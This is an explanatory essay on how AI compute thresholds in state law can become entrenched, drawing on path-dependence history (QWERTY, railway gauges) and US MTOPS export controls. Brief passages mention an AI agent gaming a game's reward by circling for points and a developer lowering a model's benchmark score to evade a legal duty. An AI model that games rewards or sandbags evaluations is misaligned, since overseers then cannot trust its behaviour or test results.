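# How early technical choices harden into entrenched AI regulatory thresholds

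## What a regulatory threshold is and when it counts as entrenched

A regulatory threshold is a stated value or category above which a legal duty applies. Three US states have enacted the same threshold for artificial intelligence (AI). California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a broadly capable model as a "frontier model" if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and they require its developer to make safety disclosures to the state. A group of researchers had suggested that figure in 2023 as an example of a possible threshold.

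Technology law contains many such numbers, and some of them outlast the reasons for choosing them. Officials can rarely wait for good evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should carry out its law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that early action may entrench policies that do not work, while delay may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, had already warned the state's governor, who asked for the report, that early choices can create lasting path dependence. Path dependence means that a present arrangement depends on early events, because each adoption makes switching more expensive or less attractive. The report still recommends using thresholds, as imperfect but necessary tools, and building in ways to change both the number and the thing it measures.

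### Bright lines and proxies

Thresholds are much older than AI law. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives two examples. The European Union places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, and the US Environmental Protection Agency opens its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The user count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the rule uses in place of what its makers care about, the platform's capacity to do harm on a large scale.

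In 1991 the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer used a speed limit to give the usual argument for regulating by proxy. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, takes up the example. A 55-mile-an-hour limit is meant to make people drive safely. Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50, so the limit gives the wrong result in some cases. It is still a better rule than "drive safely", because drivers know beforehand what the law demands and the police can enforce it without arguing about anyone's judgement. Lawyers call this kind of rule a bright line.

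AI legislators also use thresholds to leave small companies alone, an aim the California Legislature wrote into its findings. A computation threshold largely achieves this by itself because computation costs money. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computation for a final training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, against $7 million for 10^25. California added a revenue threshold as well. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of the duties apply only to a company that has crossed the computation threshold and also took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

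A bright-line rule can be over-inclusive, catching cases that its purpose does not require it to catch, or under-inclusive, missing cases that it should catch. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made famous the example of a ban on vehicles in a park. If the city council wanted only to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out electric cars. If the council wanted to stop loud music, the ban is under-inclusive because anyone may still carry in a loudspeaker. Rules that people can follow usually have some errors of this kind, so the errors alone do not show that the drafters did badly.

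### Three kinds of AI threshold

Most AI thresholds in force today use training compute, the total number of operations performed in training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. This total is easy to confuse with chip speed, which chip makers quote in operations per second. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 processor, running at 312 trillion operations per second for a week, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a developer would need some 53,000 such chips running for ten weeks to reach 10^26.

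A developer can calculate this total before training the model, from its design and the amount of training data. For a language model, the usual rough formula is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, so a model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^25 operations. Companies already do this calculation to budget for chips. A regulator can therefore attach duties to the training run itself, such as securing the model against theft, and a cloud provider can check the count without seeing the model's design. The state laws weaken this advantage a little because they also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which Heim and Koessler had advised leaving out, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it through further training.

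A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A legal duty could begin at a given score. Unlike computation, which reflects only what went into a model, a score reflects what the model can do. But no one can score a model before it is trained, benchmarks become outdated quickly, and a developer who wanted to avoid the duty might lower a model's score on that test without giving up much real ability.

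A capability level is a described ability, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, that triggers safeguards when a model reaches it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that capability is a better proxy for risk than training compute, and easier to assess than risk itself. Other industries limit risk directly. US aviation rules, for instance, cap the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. The paper considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable in 2024 for such limits. California's law also relies on capability levels, but each large developer sets its own and must publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

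Training compute is the measure least directly tied to the harm that worries legislators. More computation tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these relationships is imprecise, and the imprecision accumulates. An imprecise threshold does less damage when crossing it only triggers further scrutiny. Heim and Koessler conclude that governments should use computation only as a first filter, to identify models that need that scrutiny, and should let evaluations of capability determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

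### When a proxy stops serving its rule

When a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve its purpose, what the rule does in practice differs from what its makers wanted. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls this gap governance misspecification, a name that comes from AI research. In a 2016 example from that field, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points would go with winning. The program scored more by circling endlessly to collect bonuses, crashing and catching fire on the way, than it could by finishing the course.

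The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 shows how wide the gap can become. The US Congress meant it to settle a long dispute over copying music at home by letting consumers copy as they liked and adding a royalty to the price of digital recorders. Congress expected the digital audio tape recorder to become a common household machine, and it wrote the Act's definitions around that product and excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. The tape recorder never became popular with households. When the recording industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover a device that copied only from a hard drive. The judges recognized that this would leave the statute with little effect, since any manufacturer could avoid it by passing the music through a computer, but they found that the wording left them no choice.

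The paper predicts that computing thresholds will fail in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford training runs above any fixed threshold. As training methods get more efficient, a growing number of capable models fall below it. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 to $5. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI repeated the warning for numerical thresholds in general and agreed that specific values would probably need updating.

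### A test for entrenchment

Misspecification concerns the fit between a rule and its purpose. Entrenchment concerns what officials do once they know that the fit has gone. It is the persistence of a parameter (a number, test or category in a rule) after the people responsible for it recognise that its original grounds no longer hold. Four conditions make this definition usable as a test:

1. The people who set the parameter treated it as provisional.
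2. The grounds on which they chose it have changed.
3. The officials responsible for it have recognised the change.
4. The text has stayed the same.

The Audio Home Recording Act fails the test because Congress did not treat its definition as provisional. Congress confidently based the definition on one product, and that choice proved wrong. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars fails the test for a different reason. Its definition of "autonomous vehicle" accidentally covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. Commentators pointed this out soon after enactment, and the legislature repealed the law and wrote a more careful one.

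Evidence that a parameter was provisional is usually in the rule's text or the record of how it was made. California's lawmakers, for example, ordered the state's Department of Technology to reassess the definition of "frontier model" every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. A change in the reasons for a threshold is harder to interpret because it doesn't necessarily imply a new number. Heim and Koessler give reasons to lower a computing threshold over time and reasons to raise it. More efficient training lets smaller runs produce models with dangerous abilities, but experience may show that the models above the threshold are harmless, and cheaper chips bring small developers under the rule. Officials can therefore agree that a threshold is out of date but disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

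Recognition is the most demanding condition. It requires some sign that those in charge saw the problem, such as a consultation paper, an official review or a minister's statement. Criticism from outsiders is not enough. The condition probably misses some real cases, since an official who expects a hard fight over an amendment has reason not to put doubts in writing. Without it, though, we could not tell entrenchment from ignorance of the problem. For the condition that the text stays the same, how long a change is delayed matters more than whether it is delayed. US agencies must normally invite comments on a proposed rule and then wait 30 days after publishing the final version before it takes effect, so a lag of some months is ordinary procedure, but a lag of ten years needs another explanation.

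Drift, by contrast, is a change in what an unchanged rule covers because the world around it has changed. The Carnegie Endowment cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations when California's law passed. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to the statute, noted that more would cross the line as computing advanced, even if the text stayed the same. The largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 into the 2020s, and at that rate a developer goes from 10^25 to 10^26 in under two years. Drift becomes entrenchment only if officials see that it has undone their reasons for the rule and still leave the rule alone. Entrenchment can also happen without drift. If testing showed that models just above a threshold posed no danger, the threshold would still cover the same models even though the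 reason for it had disappeared.

An old threshold is not necessarily entrenched. Stable thresholds are useful because developers plan training runs well ahead and need to know which duties will apply. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argues for keeping the definition of the frontier constant across states. A Michigan bill ignores computation and covers any company that spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. If five or ten more states each wrote their own version, developers would face a patchwork of rules. If officials review changed evidence and keep a number for a reason like this, the number has new grounds and is not entrenched. But "consistency" is also an easy excuse for doing nothing, so a fair check is whether officials compared the number with an alternative before deciding to keep it.

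### Five forces that hold a number in place

Five forces could keep a parameter in a rule after its grounds have gone, and they are the ones to look for in any particular case:

- Companies that have spent money to comply with one line stand to lose part of that investment if the line moves.
- Amending the text takes legal steps, from a notice in an official journal to a new act of a legislature, and each step costs time and invites opposition.
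- Legislators elsewhere copy the parameter, after which a change in one place breaks the match with all the others.
- Some groups gain from the present line, such as firms that sit just below it, and they have a motive to defend it.
- The original reasons get lost as the number passes from document to document, until nobody can tell what evidence would justify a different one.

Economists' formal models of lock-in for technical standards, such as railway gauges, deal mainly with the cost of switching and the benefit of using the same standard as one's neighbours. Lock-in of a legal threshold also depends on the procedure for amending it and the politics around that procedure.

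New York and Illinois have already copied California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, including the clause on later fine-tuning. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the New York legislature rewrote its statute to bring it closer to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard. California's review procedure could lead to more copying, because the state's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the purposes of the state law.

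California's threshold is harder to change than it might have been. An earlier version of the bill let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. According to an analysis for the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the drafters removed that power, along with several other provisions, to address opponents' objections. Instead, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes in a yearly report, and the Legislature has to pass another bill to change the threshold.

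## Railway gauges and keyboards: why early technical standards persist

No law requires anyone to type on a QWERTY keyboard, and private companies chose most of North America's early railway gauges. Yet both the keyboard and the most common gauge have outlasted the circumstances that produced them by more than a century. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how this happens and whether it does any harm. Regulators can use this debate to distinguish a threshold that is merely old from one that should have been changed.

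### Arthur's model of adoption

The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers have no initial preference, but each side becomes more attractive as more of them use it. The early mix is random, and a chance event such as a dog running into the road can help one side get ahead. Once its lead is large enough, everyone else joins it. The winning side need not be the better one, and a small payment to individual drivers would not get them to switch.

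Arthur turned this idea into a model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published the standard version in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters choose one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out, and they keep what they chose. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable to users as more people adopt it, because its makers learn from experience or because users gain from being compatible. The table gives part of a numerical example that the economic historian Douglas Puffert adapted from Arthur in his survey *Path Dependence*.

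| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter who prefers A: payoff from A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Adopter who prefers A: payoff from B | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Adopter who prefers B: payoff from A | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Adopter who prefers B: payoff from B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

Suppose people choose in turn between two technologies, A and B. Each person gets 10 points from the technology they naturally prefer or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of the one they choose. A lead of more than 20 adopters therefore outweighs anyone's preference. If 36 of the first 50 adopters prefer A, the next person who prefers B would get 11.4 points from B and 11.6 from A, and so picks A. Everyone afterwards also picks A, and its lead can only grow. If eight of those 36 people had preferred B, the count would be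 28 to 22 and either technology could still win. When each new adopter is equally likely to prefer A or B, it takes a little over 400 adoptions on average for one technology to gain a lead of more than 20. An observer who knew every payoff, but not the order in which people arrived, could not predict the winner.

Neither technology is better for everyone in that example. Arthur also considered a case in which all adopters are alike and one technology is better in the long run. A gives its first adopter 10 points, and this benefit rises by one point for every ten people who have adopted it. B gives only 4 points at first, but its benefit rises by three points for every ten adopters. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and no one ever chooses B. Yet if the benefits rise in steps of ten adopters, a hundred people who all chose B would receive 1,750 points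 in total, compared with 1,450 if they all chose A. A modest subsidy soon becomes too small to change the outcome. After fifty adoptions, A gives the next person 15 points and B still gives 4, so a government would have to offer more than 11 points to persuade that person to try B.

### David and the typewriter

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the best-known real example. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine's metal typebars struck the paper from below, out of the typist's sight, so when one jammed, the typist could type a string of identical letters before noticing. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams, and mechanics at the gunmaker Remington finished the layout after the firm took on manufacturing in 1873.

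QWERTY was not yet secure at the start of the 1880s, when David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Rival makers then built typewriters with no typebars to jam, and some used an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. By the mid-1890s, engineers had largely removed the mechanical reason for QWERTY, but the industry standardized on it anyway.

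David attributes QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the beginning. A typewriter was more useful to an office if trained typists knew its keyboard, and training was more useful to a typist if many offices owned the matching machine. David calls this technical interrelatedness. Each new office or typist that adopted the layout made the whole system cheaper to use, which is an economy of scale. Typists could not easily unlearn a keyboard, but manufacturers could rearrange the keys at little cost, so the manufacturers adapted. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

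David concluded that competition had driven the industry too early into "the wrong system". His evidence was the keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had suggested that this layout was so much faster that an employer would recover the cost of retraining typists within ten days of their return to work.

### The missing Navy study

Economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis describe their search for the Navy's report in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a magazine version of their research. Several major libraries had no copy, and they finally found one with an organization called Dvorak International, in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse.

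The Navy's report compared 14 typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards, whose speed rose by 75 percent, with 18 who took further training on QWERTY and improved by 28 percent. The Navy measured the two groups differently. For the Dvorak group it compared the first test with the last, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. The report also did not explain how the Navy had chosen the typists. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was a naval officer at the time, and Earle Strong, a professor who later ran a separate government test, said Dvorak had conducted the experiment himself.

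Strong's 1950s test for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, favoured QWERTY. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days of practice on Dvorak, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists practising on QWERTY. In 1973 a study at the manufacturer Western Electric found a gain of only 2.6 percent after 104 hours on Dvorak. QWERTY also faced stronger early competition than popular accounts suggest. One often-told story credits its victory to a single typing contest in Cincinnati in 1888, but in a demonstration a few months later a typist on a rival keyboard typed 142 words a minute for five minutes. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative.

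Liebowitz and Margolis's attack on the Navy evidence succeeds, but much of David's history still holds. Puffert points out that they never answered David's argument that schools and manuals taught touch typing first on QWERTY. They suggested that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but did not show that any did so in the years that mattered. Puffert also cites the ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient than the alternatives, while the studies Liebowitz and Margolis preferred put the gap at 2 to 6 percent. On either figure, QWERTY may be slightly worse. That does not mean anyone should pay to replace it, and Puffert agrees with Liebowitz and Margolis on this point.

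### Three degrees of path dependence

An outcome can therefore depend on history without being a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, divide path dependence into three degrees:

- *First-degree*: an early choice shapes later ones, but no alternative would have been better.
- *Second-degree*: another choice would have been better, but nobody could have known this at the time. People may regret the result, and it is costly to change.
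- *Third-degree*: someone knew, or could have found out, that another choice was better, and there was a feasible way to reach it at a cost below the benefit. The inferior choice survived anyway.

They illustrate the scheme with the contest between two videotape formats, VHS and Beta. If the formats were equally good, the victory of VHS was first-degree. If Beta was better but this emerged only later, it was second-degree. If most buyers preferred Beta from the start but did not know that others agreed with them, it was third-degree. (The two economists think that VHS deserved to win, because its larger cassette allowed longer recordings.)

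Only third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that markets produce it often, because people who would gain from a better standard have a reason to pay for the change. In Arthur's second example, a company that owned technology B could sell it cheaply to early adopters and recover the loss later. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan's 2009 laboratory market experiments also found no case of participants staying with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). Puffert replies that subsidizing a better technology requires foresight. If nobody yet knows that B will be better, nobody will subsidize it, and such ignorance is common when a technology is new.

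A regulatory threshold would count as a mistake only if it met the third-degree standard. If officials choose a number on thin evidence and learn ten years later that another would have worked better, that is second-degree path dependence, and they made no avoidable error in choosing it. A critic who says they are wrong to keep it must identify a better threshold and show that there is a legal route to it and that the benefit exceeds the cost of the change, including the legislature's time and the money companies have spent on compliance. Entrenchment requires only that officials know their reasons for the threshold no longer hold and still leave the text alone. A threshold can therefore be entrenched without being a mistake, if every replacement would cost more than it is worth.

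Lawmakers, however, largely determine how hard a number is to amend when they decide who may change it and by what procedure. Liebowitz and Margolis count an error as third-degree if a feasible improvement existed at any time, including in the past. On that view, legislators who expect a number to become outdated and could easily provide for its revision may err on the day they pass the law, even if every later decision to leave the number alone is reasonable. But the two economists also note, following the economist Oliver Williamson, that parties to a political bargain sometimes deliberately make it hard to alter so that neither side can back out. California's drafters may have struck a bargain of this kind when they responded to opponents by dropping the Attorney General's power to adjust which AI developers the law covered.

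### How 4 feet 8.5 inches spread

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is an example of a standard that persisted for decades, at a cost, and then changed rapidly. The coal tramways near Newcastle, where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience, mostly used a gauge of 4 feet 8 inches. Stephenson used the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, but added half an inch to give the wheels more room. His main rivals for the contract had planned on 5 feet 6 inches. The line opened in 1830 as the model of good practice, and visiting American engineers adopted its gauge at home.

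By 1832, when a New York commission reported that the wheels should be "about five feet" apart, American railways were already using four gauges between 4 feet 8.5 inches and 5 feet. *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* describes how the promoters of one Ohio line reportedly liked the whistle on a locomotive that another customer had cancelled, bought the engine, and built their track to fit its 4-foot-10-inch wheels. Most of Ohio's other railways then matched that line. Builders could usually choose a gauge freely only where no railway existed yet, because a line with a different gauge from its neighbours could not exchange trains with them.

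Britain also had competing gauges. From the mid-1830s some locomotive builders found Stephenson's gauge too cramped for powerful engines, and the Great Western Railway built its large network at 7 feet. New engine designs soon removed much of the wider gauge's advantage, but the company ran trains on it for more than half a century, until 1892.

In North America the share of railway mileage with a gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches fell from 80 percent in the late 1830s to 55 percent in the early 1860s. By the mid-1860s the eastern half of the continent had nine gauge regions. From an average point on the network, a train could reach only about 18 percent of the continent's track without meeting a different gauge. Trade between regions then made the differences expensive, and the railways converted one region after another. The share of track a train could reach rose to 42 percent in 1870 and 68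 percent in 1885.

### The conversion of 1886

By 1885 the largest remaining exception was the South, where most lines used a 5-foot gauge. At the border, workers had to lift each car with a steam hoist and exchange its wheel assemblies. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how the southern railways stopped their trains early on 31 May 1886 and, over the next 36 hours, moved one rail three inches inward on 13,000 miles of track. They chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches to match the Pennsylvania Railroad, which was close enough to the standard for trains to run through. The share of southern track compatible with the rest of the country rose from 29 percent in 1885 to 92 percent in 1887.

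Most of the region's major carriers belonged to the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, a cartel formed in 1875 to stop price wars. Its railway members decided in July 1885 to convert the following year, and in February 1886 they committed to the two days. They had to convert together because no company could gain much by going first. A line on the edge of the region would only have moved the break in gauge from one end of its track to the other, and a line in the interior would have cut itself off from its neighbours.

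Preparation reduced the work left for those two days. On the line from Atlanta to Chattanooga, according to *The Night the Railroad Moved*, crews had already driven spikes three inches inside the old rail, so nobody had to measure on the day. Companies narrowed the wheels of some locomotives and cars beforehand. They also cancelled freight trains and gathered their cars at a few large depots, according to a contemporary account in Chest of Books' *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 3*.

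The railways also expected to share the gain. Gross estimates that the conversion cost at least $1.2 million in the money of the time. One company spent about 1.6 times the direct annual cost of its breaks in gauge, so it could expect to recover the money in under two years. On shorter routes from the northern ports, the railways' share of freight rose from 40 to 56 percent, at the expense of steamships. Because the cartel held its prices steady, the railways kept the savings. Gross argues that without collusion or mergers the conversion might not have happened at that time or on that scale. Typists had no comparable organization. Higher conversion costs may deter even organized railways. Spain has kept its own gauge because converting would cost an estimated $5 billion.

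### When a standard becomes law

Governments fixed a few of these gauges by statute, for different reasons. Canadian legislators, who had seen the problems that mixed gauges caused in Britain, imposed 5 feet 6 inches in 1851. The backers of one Ontario railway wanted 4 feet 8.5 inches so that its trains could run through between New York and Michigan, but they had to open at the legal gauge in 1854. They added a third rail for American trains only in 1865 and 1866. North Carolina banned the southern 5-foot gauge to try to steer trade to its own ports.

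British coal wagons show how a rule can keep an inefficient technology in use. In the nineteenth century many collieries owned the wagons that carried their coal, and regulation protected these collieries from unfair treatment by the railways. By the early twentieth century the wagons were small, old and badly braked, but the railways still had to carry them at set rates or pay heavy compensation. Puffert cites estimates by the historian Peter Scott that larger wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. The small wagons stayed in use until the government nationalized both industries after the Second World War. Puffert thinks this may be a true third-degree case, though nobody has calculated whether the savings would have justified the cost of changing the law earlier.

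The most important difference between a voluntary standard and a legal one is that individual users cannot abandon a legal standard. Anyone who prefers the Dvorak layout can now switch a computer to it with little effort beyond relearning the keys. Liebowitz and Margolis treat the small number of people who switch as evidence that QWERTY is good enough. This reasoning fails for a legal threshold because a company that thinks the law draws the line in the wrong place cannot adopt a better one for itself. Universal compliance is therefore not evidence that the line is a good one. An entrepreneur also cannot subsidize the first users of a better threshold and profit later. Companies can lobby, stay below the line or leave the jurisdiction.

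Law makes coordination easier because an amendment can move everyone to a new threshold on the same day, while the southern railways needed a cartel to arrange a simultaneous change of gauge. But the railway managers who organized that change also collected the savings. Legislators who correct a threshold bear the political burden of reopening it, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

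## US limits on exports of computers and encryption

The United States has had a legal threshold on computing power before. In 1991 the Commerce Department began using a single figure for a computer's theoretical speed to decide whether it needed an export licence. Presidents could change the level without a new act of Congress, and did so seven times between 1993 and early 2002, raising it almost a thousandfold. The measure itself was much harder to change. Government and industry experts agreed by 2000 that it was obsolete, but it stayed in force until 2006.

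### Measuring a computer in MTOPS

Fast computers help engineers design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft, so the US government wanted to keep the fastest ones from countries such as China and Russia. As a proxy for military usefulness, it used Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Unlike training compute, CTP was a rate and a fixed property of the machine.

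Exporters calculated the rating from a machine's design, without running any program on it. They multiplied the highest rate at which each processor could add or multiply by a factor for word length, the number of bits in each number. The factor was one third plus the word length divided by 96, so a 64-bit operation counted in full and a 16-bit operation counted as a half. If several processors shared a memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others counted as three quarters. Eight 1,000-MTOPS processors sharing a memory were therefore rated at 1,000 + 7 × 750 = 6,250 MTOPS.

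This formula became less accurate in the late 1990s, when chip makers gave cheap processors extra instructions for sound and video that handle several short numbers at once. A chip that did four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation scored twice as high as before, although its 64-bit arithmetic, which matters most in scientific work, was no faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, dropped CTP in 2006. Its rule, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, put the exaggeration at up to a factor of two. CTP also ignored how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory, which often limits its real speed.

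### The levels and the machines

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers of risk. Tier 3 held 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and had a lower level for military buyers than for civilian buyers. The table gives the general level for high-performance computers before 1996 and the Tier 3 levels from 1996 onwards.

| Date | Licence level (MTOPS) | Machines on the general market |
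|---|---|---|
| 1993–94 | Raised from 195 to 1,500 | Intel 386, a PC chip already some years old: about 6 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military; 7,000 civilian | US-made computers of 4,000 to 5,000 widely available, by one estimate |
| August 1999 | 12,300 civilian; 6,500 military from January 2000 | Single-processor personal computers pass 2,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian; 12,500 military | Clusters of ordinary parts reach about 70,000 |
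| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Fastest mass-market chip: 3,000 to 4,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Eight-processor computers expected at 26,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 processors approach 190,000, but only one of ten named firms makes them |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new unit) | Chip makers expect a single processor of just under 0.04 by the end of 2007 |

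Ordinary personal computers exceeded the military threshold in 1999. After that, the licence level stayed well above the performance of any single mass-market chip, but buyers could instead link ordinary computers into a cluster that worked on one problem. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, confirmed in February 2000 that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy. A country that could not import a 30,000 MTOPS computer could assemble something faster, though clusters were harder to operate and unsuited to some problems. An analysis from the laboratory warned that ignoring this "leads to a false sense of security".

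### Congress writes 2,000 into statute

Until 1997 the thresholds existed only in regulations. After the 1996 change, computers went to China and Russia without licences, including 17 that reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally. In November 1997 the U.S. Congress put a threshold into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The heads of five departments and agencies then had ten days to object, and one written objection was enough to require a licence.

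The President could set a different level, but only after sending Congress a report on three subjects:

- how far other countries already supplied computers between the old level and the new one;
- every militarily significant use for computers at the new level;
- what those uses would mean for national security.

The new level took effect 180 days after the report. The act also ordered the Commerce Department to check on every exported computer above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery, and gave the President no power to change that threshold. Congress later added a clause tying it to the first one.

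The statutory figure of 2,000 MTOPS was the same as the 1996 military level. According to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), officials could neither explain nor document the choice of that number. They had relied on a Stanford University study for the 1996 changes, but that study had concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control.

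GAO also criticized the Stanford study for offering no empirical evidence for that conclusion. GAO's own enquiries among foreign manufacturers suggested that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. The 2,000 threshold may therefore have been defensible in 1996, but officials left no record of their reasons for choosing it, so their successors had no way to tell when those reasons no longer applied.

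The notices identified few computers that needed an export licence. GAO counted 4,092 high performance computers that the government approved for sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999, and only 141 of them, or 3.4 percent, had needed a licence. The count does not show how many doubtful sales the notice requirement deterred.

### The waiting period

The 180-day wait became a serious problem in 1999. In July President Clinton decided to raise the levels, and the Bureau of Export Administration (later renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security) carried out the decision in two stages through its rule *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999). The civilian licence level rose from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS at once. The notification level, which the statute governed, had to stay at 2,000 MTOPS until 23 January 2000, and the increase in the military licence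 level was delayed until the same date.

During those months, Apple and IBM effectively could not sell single-processor personal computers in some markets. Apple made a television advertisement in which tanks guarded its new desktop computer. The administration had already concluded that machines of up to 6,500 MTOPS were too widely available to control, but exporters still had to obey the lower limit for half a year.

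Industry lobbied for a shorter review period for computer exports and met almost no resistance in Congress. The House voted 415 to 8 to cut the period to 60 days (Odessey, 2000, *House Passes Provision to Cut Computer Export Review to 60 Days*). The Senate followed by 86 to 11, although the administration had asked for only 30 days (Disarmament Diplomacy, 2000, *Senate Relaxes Computer Export Regulations*). The 60-day period became law in October 2000.

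The shorter wait let new levels take effect sooner, but it also gave Congress less time to examine the justifications for them, which were still poor. Under the old rule, the notification level of 28,000 MTOPS that the President announced in August 2000 did not take effect until late February 2001. In 2006, a new level took effect 80 days after the President's report.

### Raising the number on thin evidence

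GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) examined whether the President's report on the August 2000 increase addressed the three subjects that the statute required. The report covered 22 military applications, while a study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments listed 172 run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The report also omitted that clusters already exceeded the new level, and it did not explain how any particular use would affect US security. Defense officials said they had no resources for an independent review.

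The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 was based on industry representatives' forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would flood the market early that year. The President's report named ten companies as producers. When the auditors contacted all ten for GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only Unisys was making such a server, and several of the others saw no market for one that powerful. The Commerce Department could have commissioned a formal study of foreign supply, but senior officials said it lacked the resources.

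American companies had little to lose from a slower increase. In 2001 they filed 16 licence applications for computers at or above the old level of 85,000 MTOPS, and the government approved all but one. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS, however, met 98 percent of the Defense Department's own military computing needs. Defense officials told the auditors that they had based the new level on what the market offered and what they thought they could control, rather than on military uses.

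The State Department accepted some of these criticisms but argued that no threshold would have worked, because clusters could do nearly everything that a controlled machine could. The Defense Department was divided on this question. An October 2001 Defense study concluded that clusters did not match the overall performance of machines from US vendors and did not justify decontrolling every class of high performance computer. The dispute shows the weakness of a process in which the threshold was easy to raise and nobody gathered the evidence. In 1998 GAO asked for an assessment of the military threat, and it was still asking for one in 2002.

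### Why the measure outlived its reasons

MTOPS nearly meets the test for entrenchment. Officials, industry representatives and academics who met in December 1997 found that real performance could differ from the MTOPS rating by a factor of two. They judged the measure still usable for single processors and advised the government to re-examine any such measure every two years. GAO found that by 2000 government and industry experts agreed MTOPS was no longer valid, but it stayed in the rules for nearly six more years. MTOPS fits the first condition least well, because the advice to treat it as provisional came six years after its adoption.

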